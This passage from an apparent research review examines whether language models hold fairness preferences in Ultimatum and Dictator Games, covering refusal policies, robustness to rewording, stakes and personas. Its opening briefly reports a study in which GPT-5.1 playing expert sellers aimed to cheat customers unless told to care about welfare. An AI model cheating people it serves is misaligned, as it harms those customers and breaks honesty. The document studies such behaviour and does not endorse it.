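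An explicit objective can matter even more. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), GPT-5.1 played experts who diagnose a customer's problem and sell the treatment, as a garage does. The customer can't tell which treatment was necessary, so the expert can cheat. In this market, experts with no stated objective aimed to cheat when they could, and so did experts told to be self-interested. Telling them to dislike inequality, or to care about total welfare, almost eliminated the cheating.

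### Refusing as a bargaining policy

A responder who refuses low offers often enough can make them less profitable for the proposer than an equal split, as in the game that Gale, Binmore and Samuelson analysed. An offer of 20%, for example, earns less if the responder accepts it less than 62.5% of the time. For an offer of any share *s* below one half, the threshold is an acceptance rate of 0.5/(1 − *s*). For an offer of 40%, refusing a little more than one time in six is enough.

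The policy costs the responder money whenever a proposer ignores it. Suppose a responder refuses 20% offers just over 37.5% of the time. Proposers who ignore the policy still offer 20%, which now earns the responder only 12.5% of the sum on average. Proposers who know about it offer 50%. If a fraction *f* of proposers know, the responder earns an average of 12.5 + 37.5*f* per cent of the sum, compared with 20% for always accepting. The responder therefore earns more with the policy if more than one proposer in five knows about it.

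A stranger in a laboratory has no way to make such a policy known, so experimenters treat a single anonymous round as a test of motives, although people may still bring habits of refusal from everyday dealings. The same language model, however, answers in many conversations, often under a public name, and proposers can find out how it plays by trying it themselves. Each conversation may be a single round, but the model's behaviour across all of them is closer to a strategy in a repeated game.

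Training also deals with the old objection that a selfish responder's threat to refuse isn't credible. Developers can train a model in advance to refuse low offers, and it will then carry out the threat even though it gains nothing in that conversation by doing so. They don't have to make it refuse consistently, because sampling already lets it accept some offers and refuse identical ones.

Whether any model has learned such a policy is a separate question. Ordinary post-training doesn't obviously reward refusing a poor split, but training for negotiation might. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes further training that teaches a small model when to concede and when to push back for its principal. Refusals learned this way would not require any concern for fairness. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, a theoretical paper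 from 2026, studies a related case in which the same two players meet repeatedly and each reacts to the other's last move. It limits both sides to a high or a low amount, with the equal split as the high one.

GPT-5 mini's average minimum acceptable offer was 0.2%, so it plainly has no policy of refusing. But in Guo's five-round games, GPT-4 sometimes refused offers to get better ones. Refusals of that kind should stop in the last round, because the proposer has no later offer to improve.

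Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, applied this test to cooperation rather than refusals. The study covered 25 models and 38 games, including repeated prisoner's dilemmas whose length the players knew. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth and final round, when the other player could no longer reward or punish it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine, then never in round ten. People usually cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round.

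Affonso interprets Claude's result as cooperation for its own sake and Gemini's as cooperation for reputation, but concedes that Claude may not have been inclined to reason backwards from the end. The evidence on individual frontier models is also thin, with only one trial against each opponent in each game. Even so, the two models behaved alike for most of the game, and only the final round showed that their cooperation depended on different things.

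The results don't transfer directly to bargaining, so a researcher would have to repeat the last-round test on refusals specifically. Anthropic's models offered 40–50% in the Ultimatum Game and the newest OpenAI models offered less, but models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not tend to demand less in negotiation.

### Whether a model can bear a cost

A person who refuses a $2 offer gives up $2, but a model loses nothing by refusing. If a fairness preference is a disposition to give up payoff, it isn't clear that a model has any payoff to give up.

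One answer is that only the pattern of choices matters. Economists usually infer preferences from what people choose and don't require evidence of feeling. Cook, Modig and colleagues take this approach in *What Do LLMs Want?*. They state that models don't want anything, but that training gives them behavioural tendencies similar to preferences. On this view, a model has the relevant kind of fairness preference if it reliably takes more money over less and gives some up for a fairer split at a steady rate.

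The first half of that condition is easy to overlook. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, money has a weight of 1 and being behind has a weight of α. Give money a weight *w* instead, and a responder accepts a share *s* when

*ws* − α(1 − 2*s*) ≥ 0

so the threshold becomes

*s* ≥ α / (*w* + 2α)

If *w* is zero, the threshold is one half for any positive α, so a responder that puts no weight on money would refuse every offer below half even if it disliked inequality only slightly. With *w* = 0.1 and α = 0.1, the threshold is 33%, the same as for a person with *w* = 1 and α = 1. Taken at face value, Mistral's average minimum of 46.7% implies about seven times as much weight on the gap as on the money. That ratio could reflect a strong aversion to inequality or very little weight on imaginary dollars.

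Researchers therefore need to establish that a model responds to money before they interpret what it gives up. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o cooperated excessively and showed limited sensitivity to incentives, while o3-mini, which reasons before answering, came closer to maximising its payoff. In *Outraged AI*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that models put emotion ahead of cost when they enforce fairness. If the cost of a refusal hardly affects a model's choice, the model isn't making the trade-off that the behavioural answer requires.

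Sceptics can object that a model sacrifices nothing even when it consistently trades off outcomes that are only described to it. The human evidence gives them some support. Cameron's Indonesian responders refused offers more readily when the money was imaginary, so an imagined loss did not affect their choices in the same way as a real one.

The size of the imaginary sum made no significant difference to Cameron's responders, but as it rose, all five products in Gu's study and three of Araujo and Uhlig's six models lowered the minimum share they would accept. DeepSeek's minimum fell by about 7 percentage points for every tenfold increase. In this respect, these models resembled people playing for real money more than people playing for imaginary money. A defender of the behavioural answer would say the models were weighing the stakes, but a model could produce the same pattern by predicting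 how people treat large sums. In either case, it loses nothing by rejecting an offer.

Behavioural evidence is enough to establish a fairness preference as defined here, because the definition doesn't require the model to feel the loss. But a single threshold can't separate a concern for fairness from indifference to money. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary how much money the model gives up for a fairer split and check that it chooses the fairer split less often as that amount rises, which they seldom do.

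A model has no real stakes of its own in a negotiation, but the user it negotiates for can. *BazaarBench* (2026) cites Project Deal, an experiment in which agents traded real goods for their users and the choice of model affected the deals those users got. An agent that refuses an offer there leaves its user without the goods. Because the user bears the loss, an agent that gives up the user's money for fairness shows something different from an Ultimatum Game responder who gives up their own. The agent may even be disloyal, depending on what the user wanted.

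### What people think a model may refuse for them

Survey participants did not object to a model refusing an offer on someone else's behalf. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked representative samples in Britain and the United States how socially appropriate various choices were. Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, which encouraged them to report the shared norm rather than their own opinion.

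In the American experiment, run in October 2025, 1,505 participants (after exclusions) rated refusals in the Ultimatum Game, some by a person and others by a model acting for a person. Niszczota and Antoniou had expected the model's refusals to seem less appropriate, reasoning that people regard machines as tools without the standing to punish anyone. They found no significant difference overall (z = −1.37, p = 0.171), or for any single offer after correcting for testing eleven offers. People may still judge the two differently, because the experiment could have missed a difference smaller than the size it was designed to detect.

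Participants were stricter about what a model offers. In the British experiment, which used the Dictator Game, they rated eight of the eleven possible splits as less appropriate when a model made them for a person than when the person made them. These eight included every split that favoured the dictator. An equal split still had the highest rating. In the American experiment, participants thought it more acceptable to refuse an offer above half if a model had made it. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that such generosity seems unfair to the person the model represents. Llama 3.2's average offer of 68% would be an offer of this kind if it were bargaining for someone.

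These judgements suggest that a principal could want low offers refused, but they come from people in two rich Western countries who were considering hypothetical cases. People might react differently if an agent's refusal cost them money. A model that refused $2 for a user who resents unfair treatment, and accepted it for one who asked only for money, would be serving both users. Neither choice would show that the model itself prefers fairness.

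## Whether the choices survive a change of wording

People play the Ultimatum Game differently when experimenters describe the same payoffs in different terms. Researchers can reword the game to test a model, since a fairness preference has to hold when only the wording changes, but if they disqualified the model just because its play changed, they would have to disqualify people too.

### What a new description did to people's offers

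In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (working paper 1991, journal version 1994), Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues had students play $10 Ultimatum Games under several descriptions. Some proposers were given the role without explanation. Others got it by finishing in the top half on a ten-question quiz, and the instructions stressed that they had earned the right to it. Some pairs divided $10 that the experimenter had "provisionally allocated" to them both. In other pairs, a seller named a price and a buyer decided whether to buy. A price of $8 gave the seller $8 and the buyer $2, and both got nothing if the buyer refused, so the payoffs were the same as in the ordinary game.

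When proposers had not earned their role and were asked to divide $10, more than 85% offered $4 or more. When the task was presented as a sale and sellers had earned their role through a quiz, fewer than 45% did. The quiz and the sale each lowered offers significantly on their own (p = 0.04 and p = 0.03, respectively). Adding either one to the other had no further significant effect, but the samples were small, with 24 pairs in the sale with unearned roles.

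Hoffman had seen a larger effect in earlier work with Matthew Spitzer, in which two people bargained face to face over $14 and one of them could take $12 if they didn't agree. All 12 pairs split the money equally when chance decided who had that power, but only 4 of 22 pairs did when people earned it in a contest.

These results also suggest that the standard instructions are not neutral. Hoffman and colleagues point out that money allocated to a pair seems to belong to both people, and that drawing roles at random may signal that the experimenter values fairness, since people often use lotteries to share things fairly. The average human offer of about 40% therefore comes from a setting that already favours sharing.

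They concluded that offers depend mainly on what proposers expect others to accept or think of them, and much less on a taste for fairness. In a Dictator Game where not even the experimenter could learn what anyone gave, two-thirds of participants gave nothing and only 4 of 36 gave $3 or more. This is a serious challenge to reading generous offers as fairness. The effects of the quiz and the sale are more ambiguous, because someone who thinks a quiz winner deserves more will offer less after winning, and so will a selfish person who expects the responder to think that.

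### Relevant and irrelevant changes

One way to classify changes of wording is by whether a fair-minded person could give them as a reason for dividing the money differently. Telling a player that they earned their role gives such a reason. So does describing the game as a sale, because people don't normally expect a seller to share the profit equally with the buyer. Writing "USD" instead of the dollar sign does not, and neither does listing *reject* before *accept*. A player with a preference for fairness may respond to the first two changes but should not respond to the last two.

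A change can be relevant even when the payoffs stay the same, as they did across all of Hoffman's Ultimatum Games. The number of words changed is not a good guide either. In *The power of moral words* (2019), people chose whether they or another participant would get 50 cents, while the other got nothing. One version described the selfish option as taking from the other participant, and another described it as demanding from them. The study found that morally loaded language changed people's choices. "Take" and "demand" lead to the same outcome here, but they can imply different wrongs, so a fair-minded person might respond to the difference.

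Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, made a similar distinction when testing twelve open models in several games, including the Ultimatum Game. Presenting the same information in another form, such as a table instead of a sentence, shifted behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content or set-up shifted it in 56 of 111. This is roughly the pattern one would hope for, although the second group also includes changes irrelevant to fairness, such as a lower sampling temperature. The evidence is weakest for the Ultimatum Game and the other one-shot games, where Bin Tareaf ran each altered version only twice and treats the results as descriptive.

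### Ten neutral wordings of the Dictator Game

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, concentrated on irrelevant changes. They wrote ten neutral versions of the Dictator Game instructions by hand and gave each one ten times to eight models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They also varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt, the standing instruction a developer places before the user's message. The eight system prompts ranged from an empty one to the long prompts behind commercial chatbots.

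Most models usually gave away half, well above the human average for this game. When models didn't split the money equally, they gave away most of it more often than they kept most of it, with Qwen 2.5 as the main exception. Claude and DeepSeek stayed close to half under nearly every variation.

Gemini was much less steady, and the share it kept changed markedly with small differences in the instructions. It was far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although both terms name the same currency and the abbreviation is no reason to share more. Replacing dollars with bitcoins would be a relevant change, because ten bitcoins are worth vastly more than ten dollars.

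Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference, but the longer ones from DeepSeek and Grok made several models more generous. Companies write such prompts to govern a model's general tone and conduct, which have no bearing on who deserves the money. A researcher who tests a model without a system prompt may therefore get different results than a customer using the same model inside a product.

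One weakness of the study is that each model converted its own free-text answers into numbers. If Gemini converted some of its answers incorrectly, those errors could account for part of the variation.

### From the dictator to the responder

These results apply only partly to the Ultimatum Game, because the recipient in the Dictator Game cannot reject an offer. A model's choices as dictator and as responder may stay the same however the prompt is worded, yet reflect a concern for fairness in only one of those roles.

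In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play each role 100 times with $100. As dictator it gave away $50 every time, and as responder it was willing to accept $1 every time. Someone who saw only the first result might expect it to refuse low offers.

Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, tested the effect of language in the Ultimatum Game itself, using a version where players could negotiate over several turns. They paired GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small Claude models. In some games they told the models to bargain in Hindi, Gujarati or Punjabi, and in the others they gave no instruction about language and let the models use English. Responders accepted 93.1% of proposals in English, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. First offers averaged 43 units out of about 100 in English and 38 in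 Punjabi.

The lower Punjabi offers could explain why responders there refused more often, but first offers in Gujarati were almost the same as in English. Sinha and colleagues repeated the games with two equivalent versions of the language instruction and with one written in the target language. Offers were still lowest in Punjabi, so the difference does not depend on one wording of the instruction. English acceptance stayed between 91.9% and 93.3%, but the original English games had no language instruction to reword, so that narrow range may show only how little the results varied between repeats.

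It is hard to say whether the language of a prompt is relevant to what counts as a fair split. The money and the players' claims to it stay the same in translation, which suggests that a fairness preference should too. But a model told to speak only Punjabi may imitate what it associates with Punjabi speakers. Researchers who want to test wording alone should study translation separately.

### Multiple choice and personas

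Wang and colleagues also tested how much the form of the answer matters. They gave four models five decisions from economic games, first asking for any number in the permitted range and then offering a list of 21 options. The list significantly changed the average answer in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision.

That figure overstates the effect of wording alone. In most of the games, the list went from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, so GPT-4o could no longer give its usual answer of $1 as a responder. Also, when a model gives the same answer every time, even a slight change in that answer is statistically significant. To test format alone, a researcher would have to keep every option available and change only how the model selects one.

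The same study assigned the models personas, such as a gender, an age or an occupation. These significantly changed 35.7% of the results overall and 51.8% for responders in the Ultimatum Game, the highest figure for any role. Choices made under a persona are poor evidence of a model's own preference, as with the selfish characters that Ferraz and colleagues assigned. But a researcher who adds "you are a student" only to set the scene may also change the result. Wang's team advise against personas unless the research requires them, and recommend free numerical answers over multiple choice.

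*Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) examined personas in more detail, using GPT-4o and open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3 families. Each run of the Dictator Game gave the model a random set of demographic traits and a personality type. Models with these personas still did not give as humans do. Their gifts tended to cluster at nothing and at half, and the same trait could push different models in opposite directions. Higher household income was associated with larger gifts in the Llama and Gemma models and smaller ones in Phi-3 and Qwen. Of 14 factors, the largest Llama model matched the human pattern on ten, while GPT-4o matched it on only two.

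The models responded more sensibly to the situation than to the persona. Eight of ten gave more to a stranger they would meet after the game than to one they would never meet, and most gave less when the rules also allowed them to take money from the other player. People behave the same way in both cases. Both changes are relevant because the first alters the relationship between the players and the second alters what the dictator can do.

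### The order of the options

The order in which options are listed should not matter, but it can determine a weak model's answer. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) tried to infer what models value from their choices between priced options. It found that the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 always chose the first option, so its choices revealed nothing about what it valued. GPT-4o showed little or no such bias. In one model that Bin Tareaf tested, swapping the order of two actions lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points.

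More capable models are usually less affected by how a question is presented. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) places models in strategic situations where a bad choice could do harm. Changing the order of the options lowered the scores of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet by only 3 to 6 points.

Order still matters when the task is to measure a model's social preferences. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave eight models a standard psychological test with six questions. Each question offers nine ways of allocating points between oneself and another person. The test takes the average number of points given to each and turns them into an angle:

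angle = arctan[(*other* − 50) / (*self* − 50)]

A player who averages 85 points for itself and 50 for the other person scores 0°, which counts as self-interested. One who averages 85 for both scores 45°, which counts as prosocial. The boundary between the two categories is about 22°.

Reversing the nine options lowered the average angle across models, most visibly in Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 Nano, but raised it in GPT-5.4. With the options in their usual order, GPT-5.4 moved from the self-interested range to the prosocial range when asked to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. Predicting is a different task from choosing, but a prompt that leaves the task unclear could produce either answer. The effect of order is harder to justify, because reversing the options doesn't change the task. Saponara and colleagues conclude that the scores do not reflect stable, human-like preferences.

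The same models were much steadier in the Centipede Game, where two players take turns either to claim 75% of a growing pot or to pass it on. Small changes to the prompt had little effect on their choices. But most models also played about the same whether passing at the last step would split the pot equally or leave both players with nothing. People responded to the prospect of a fair ending, so the models that overlooked this important difference were stable for the wrong reason.

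### Defaults and near-synonyms

A suggested answer can also influence a model, and the effect depends on the suggestion's wording. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, in games where they decided how much to take from a shared resource or contribute to a common fund. The prompt filled in a number beforehand and used one of four sentences to tell the model it could change that number. A model might follow the number closely under one sentence and almost ignore it under another that meant practically the same. In both games, the sentence ending "select whatever number you prefer" weakened the number's influence.

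People also tend to keep default options, so a model that does so is not unusual. The problem is that its choices change between near-identical sentences. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found similar effects when models compared two items. Asking which item they would "select first" instead of which they "prefer" might favour names early in the alphabet, but the researchers could find no obvious reason for most of the differences between prompts.

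Montero-Porras et al. and Saponara et al. both switched off the models' reasoning so that they could read the probability of each answer directly. Their results may not hold when the same models reason before answering, which is how many people now use them.

### The same payoffs in another story

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, propose a general score for stability. If *p* and *q* are a model's choice probabilities under two descriptions with the same payoffs, and *m* is their average, the score is

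*R* = 1 − [KL(*p*, *m*) + KL(*q*, *m*)] / (2 ln 2)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. A score of 1 means that the model chose identically under both descriptions, and 0 means that its choices had nothing in common.

Their example uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. GPT-4 cooperated in none of 300 runs when the story was a business meeting and in about 296 of 300 when it was a conversation between friends. Those figures give a score of about 0.05.

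The evidence is limited. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read the rates off charts in an earlier study by Lorè and Heydari instead of running models, then shrank the differences by 30% as a precaution. The earlier study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, all long out of date, on four games, none of which was the Ultimatum Game.

The score also treats every change as irrelevant if the payoffs stay the same. If we count only whether they offered $4 or more, Hoffman's students would score at most 0.87, and they would lose points for responding to an earned role and a sale. Friendship is a good reason to cooperate, so GPT-4's low score doesn't count against a fairness preference, though people don't typically switch so sharply. GPT-3.5 scored highest of the three models largely because it seldom cooperated in either story.

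### How much variation is too much

A usable rule should compare the effects of irrelevant changes with those of relevant ones. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) used such a rule in a bargaining task, with two new versions of every prompt and pass criteria set in advance. One criterion required changing the incentives to have at least 1.15 times the effect of changing the framing, in every wording. The results met this criterion, and the effects of framing stayed within 20% of their original values.

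For the Ultimatum Game, a researcher could write ten neutral wordings, some with the options reversed, and use all ten in two situations that differ in a relevant way. Each situation would then have a range of rejection rates across the wordings. Let *r* be the width of the wider range and *D* the distance between the midpoints of the two ranges. A researcher who used only the least favourable wording in each situation could measure an effect as small as *D* − *r*. If *r* is as large as *D*, the effect could disappear. If *r* is at most half of *D*, at least half of the effect remains whichever wordings the researcher chooses.

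The rule is therefore that **irrelevant rewording may move the rejection rate by at most half as much as a relevant change does**. The relevant change must also have a clear effect in the expected direction. Otherwise, a model that accepts everything would pass, since neither change would affect its rejection rate. The researcher has to decide which changes are relevant before seeing any results, because it would be easy to find a reason afterwards for every inconvenient difference.

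Human results suggest a scale for judging how much neutral rewording changes a model's rejection rate. In the experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, responders rejected an 8–2 split 26 percentage points more often when the proposer had passed over 5–5 than when the proposer had no choice. If a model showed the same difference, a tolerance of half that size would allow neutral rewording to move its rejection rate by up to 13 percentage points.

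Measuring the effect of wording takes more runs than most studies use. Suppose a model's true rejection rate is 44% under each of ten wordings. With 100 runs per wording, the highest and lowest measured rates would differ by about 15 points by chance alone, enough to fail the test. With 1,000 runs per wording, they would differ by about 5 points.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, provide figures that can be used to try out the rule, though the figures measure cooperation in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of a model. They wrote the same strategic persona as plain text, as a fuller description and as a table. Separately, they described the game in terms of either morality or risk. The accompanying table gives the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of change produced.

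| Model | Same persona in another format | Moral or risk description of the game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 |

If the moral and risk descriptions count as relevant and the personas match, all four models fail. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time with the plain persona and 23% with the fuller one, a far larger shift than any description of the game produced. Much of this shift comes from repeated play, because each copy reacts to the other's moves. Against opponents with fixed strategies, the same change of persona shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points, so a single round of the Ultimatum Game might show a smaller effect. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the steadiest of the four, but its results differed by 7.7 points between formats, and the rule would allow only 4.4.

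## Whether the choices respond to what moves people

A model that always gives the same answer will pass any test that only rewords the question. Consistency across rewordings means more if the model's answers also change where people's do, such as when the stakes rise or when nobody chose the offer. Matching the human average in one version of the game is weaker evidence, because a model can arrive at a single number for many reasons.

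A model's average offer can be close to people's even when it responds differently to the stake and the possibility of refusal. Polachek and colleagues gave ten models the instructions that Andersen's team had used in Indian villages, where proposers offered 19% of the sum on average. GPT-4 offered 23%, closer to the villagers' average than all but one of the other models. But as the stake rose from 20 to 2,000 rupees, the villagers' average offer fell from 24% to 14%, while GPT-4's rose from 17% to 32%. When the other player could not refuse, GPT-4 gave away nearly half, although people usually give less in that situation.

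Matching the whole pattern would rule out cruder explanations, such as a fixed rule for dividing money, though not imitation. We have little reason to explain a model's choices the way we explain people's if it doesn't react as people do.

| Change to the game | What people do | What models do |
|---|---|---|
| The responder loses the power to reject | Give less, about 25% instead of 42% | Five of ten gave less and five gave more (Polachek and colleagues) |
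| The stakes rise | Refuse the same share less often | Minimum acceptable offers fell in three of six models (Araujo and Uhlig) and all five products (Gu) |
| Chance sets the offer | Accept lower offers | No known test |
| Rejecting doesn't hurt the proposer | Reject much less often, though some still do | No known test |

### Ten models as proposers

Polachek's team queried the models between February 2025 and January 2026, as proposers in the Ultimatum Game and as dictators. They used Andersen's four stakes, from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and added a fifth stake of 200,000. In half of the runs the player already had 493 rupees, roughly what some of the villagers had earned beforehand, and in the other half nothing. With 150 runs for each combination of role, stake and starting money, every model was due to make 3,000 decisions.

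Andersen's instructions encourage low offers with the argument that a responder who wants money should accept anything above zero, so the proposer should offer as little as possible. The villagers received the same argument, so their 19% is a better comparison for these models than the usual human average of about 40%.

The table gives each model's average over the four stakes that the villagers also faced. The last column gives regression estimates of how many percentage points the sentence "Respond as if you are human" added to the offer when the researchers included it near the end of a second version of the Ultimatum Game prompt.

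| Model | Ultimatum Game offer | Dictator Game gift | Effect of the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 31% | +0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 24% | +0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | 14% | −2.5 |
| Opus 4.1 | 20% | 4% | +20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 0% | +7.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 39% | −6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 46% | +5.1 |
| GPT-4 | 23% | 49% | +15.0 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | 37% | +30.3 |
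| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 8% | +3.4 |

(The model names are the paper's labels. The identifiers in its appendix suggest that "GPT-5.1" was GPT-5 and "Opus 4.1" was Claude Opus 4.5.)

GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o offered more than the villagers at every stake both faced, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro offered less at every one. The other four models offered more than the villagers at some stakes and less at others. This grouping is based on the paper's tables and differs in places from the one in its discussion.

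#### Removing the power to reject

Only the first five models in the table gave less as dictators than in the Ultimatum Game. A proposer who had been raising offers to avoid a refusal would do the same, while one who cared only about fairness would give half in both games. The other five models gave more as dictators, which fits neither motive. Polachek and colleagues interpret this as a failure to understand the strategic difference between the games.

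Another possible explanation is the wording of the prompts. The Ultimatum Game prompt contains a fairly long argument that the responder will accept any positive amount, while the Dictator Game prompt contains a shorter argument for keeping the money. Some models may have been following the longer argument. The villagers never played the Dictator Game, so we don't know whether people would have given less under these instructions.

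The division into five and five is also less clear-cut because some models' results changed with the stake. At 2,000 rupees, Sonnet 4.5 offered more in the Ultimatum Game (40%) than as dictator (20%), as people do, but it reversed the order at 20,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo reversed it at 200,000. GPT-5.1 always offered more in the Ultimatum Game, but the gap was 30 percentage points at 2,000 rupees and only about one point at 200,000. Worry about refusals doesn't obviously explain why the gap would be so much larger in the middle of the range.

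DeepSeek-R1 generates reasoning before it answers, and two published examples show how it may have come to treat the games differently. The prompt never names the Ultimatum Game, but the reasoning identifies it and includes the remark "I remember from studies that people don't always act purely rationally." It cites typical offers of 30–40% and frequent refusals below 20%, alternates between the textbook answer and a human one, and settles on 5 rupees out of 20. The model's most common offer overall, however, was 1 rupee. A model can therefore give less in the Dictator Game because it has learned the published results for the Ultimatum Game.

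#### Raising the stakes

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model that offered a steadily smaller share as the stakes rose, from 5.9% of 20 rupees to almost nothing at 200,000. Polachek and colleagues suggest that the model can take the stakes into account. But much of the decline could be arithmetic. If the smallest positive offer is 1 rupee, that is 5% of 20 rupees but only 0.05% of 2,000. A proposer who always offered a rupee or two would be giving a shrinking share without responding to the stakes.

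A steady decline is also a debatable standard, because the pooled human experiments show almost no effect of stakes on Ultimatum Game offers. A model with flat offers would match those results. Offers from Kimi K1.5 and the Opus model rose and fell sharply as the stakes increased, which average human offers don't do. Kimi K1.5 offered 0.5% of 200 rupees, 19% of 2,000 and 0.5% of 20,000. The Opus model offered 23% at the lowest stake, 37% at the next and 8% at the one after.

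Nine of the ten models also offered less when they already had 493 rupees, although having that money made no significant difference to the villagers. GPT-4 and Kimi lowered their offers by about 15 percentage points. A concern for fairness would hardly lead a richer player to share less with a stranger.

#### Repeating an instruction

The added sentence raised seven models' offers, though the increase was tiny for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had no detectable effect on GPT-5.1 and lowered the offers of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Sonnet 4.5. The original prompt already began by asking for a response "as if you are human", so the sentence added no new information. It also gave the models no reason to divide the money differently. With the sentence added, Sonnet 4.5 offered exactly 30% in all 1,500 runs, regardless of the stake or its starting wealth.

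For some models, repeating the instruction changed offers more than changing the rules of the game did. Removing the responder's power to reject lowered the Opus model's average offer by 16 points, while repeating the instruction raised it by 21. Offers from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by about 14 points between the two games but moved by half a point or less when the instruction was repeated. These two models are the best candidates here for a stable, human-like response, at least as proposers.

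Even so, every prompt asked the ten models to play the part of a human, so the results are better evidence of how they portray people than of what they would choose for themselves.

Such findings can also go out of date quickly, as the two Gemini models show. Gemini 1.5 Pro offered 2% on average, and its successor offered 38%. Affonso found similarly large changes between generations in games of cooperation. Cooperation rose from 8% to 57% in Google's models and fell from 50% to 1.5% in OpenAI's smaller models. Researchers therefore have to repeat the experiment to learn how a new model responds to stakes.

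### Responders, stakes and the price of refusing

In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, DeepSeek, Gemma and the smaller Llama lowered their minimum acceptable offer as the sum rose, while GPT-5 mini and Mistral didn't change theirs. The larger Llama raised its minimum by almost 3 points on average for each tenfold increase, but only because of the runs in which it played for itself against another AI. According to the paper's most detailed regression, its minimum in those runs rose from about 2% of $10 to about 53% of $10,000, while it fell slightly in the other pairings.

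The more uniform decline that Gu found in five consumer products is the closest match between models and people on any of the four treatments. But it is weak evidence about fairness, because people with nearly any motive refuse less when more money is at stake.

A more informative test would check whether models, like people, weigh the degree of unfairness against cost. Wu and colleagues tested this with a bystander who could pay to punish someone for dividing 30 units unequally with another person. Human bystanders punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. In GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models, punishment jumped when the split went from 15–15 to 16–14 and stayed about as high up to 20–10. Cost generally affected the models less than it affected people.

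These models punished much more often than people did, with odds about 12 times the human figure for o3-mini and 35 times for GPT-3.5. They seem to follow a rule to punish any inequality, without much regard to its size or what the punishment costs. The high rate of punishment alone is therefore not good evidence that the models care about fairness more than people do.

### Chance offers and harmless rejections

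In Blount's experiment, people demanded less than half as much when a random draw set the offer as when a self-interested proposer did. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for a language model. Such a comparison would distinguish a model that responds to unfair treatment from one that responds only to the size of its share.

The nearest substitute is Araujo and Uhlig's comparison of human and AI proposers. When the model played for itself, the prompts differed almost only in whether "someone" or "another artificial intelligence model" would make the proposal, so the wording is less of a problem than in their comparison between playing and advising. If the model treated an AI proposer as a mechanism that can't be blamed, it should have demanded less from the AI than from a person.

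The smaller Llama's minimum was 43 percentage points lower for an AI proposer, and DeepSeek's was 6 points lower. Gemma's was 10 points higher, and the larger Llama's was 25 points higher. For GPT-5 mini and Mistral, the difference was less than a point. The models therefore did not respond to AI proposers in a consistent way. Even if they had, an AI proposer would be a poor substitute for a random draw, because it still chooses what to offer.

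Experimenters can also vary blame without changing who makes the offer. Capraro and Rodriguez Lara (2025) describe a 2019 study by Casal and colleagues in which proposers could enlarge the sum at a charity's expense before dividing it. Responders were more willing to reject unfair offers when they knew the proposer had done this. A rule based only on the size of the offer would not predict this reaction.

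There is also no known published test of a language model in the impunity game, where rejecting an offer costs the proposer nothing. If a model rejected offers as often there as in the Ultimatum Game, its rejections would not depend on whether they punish the proposer. If it rejected offers somewhat less often but still rejected some, it would resemble the human responders Yamagishi's group studied, and pride would be as good an explanation as fairness.

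Neither test would be difficult to run. In the prompt from *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, the responder learns that the proposer "has decided" on the offer and that both players get nothing if it is rejected. Changing the first statement would create a chance-set offer, and changing the second would create an impunity game. Without such tests, we can't compare models with humans on the results that are most informative about motives.

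### Fehr–Schmidt numbers for models

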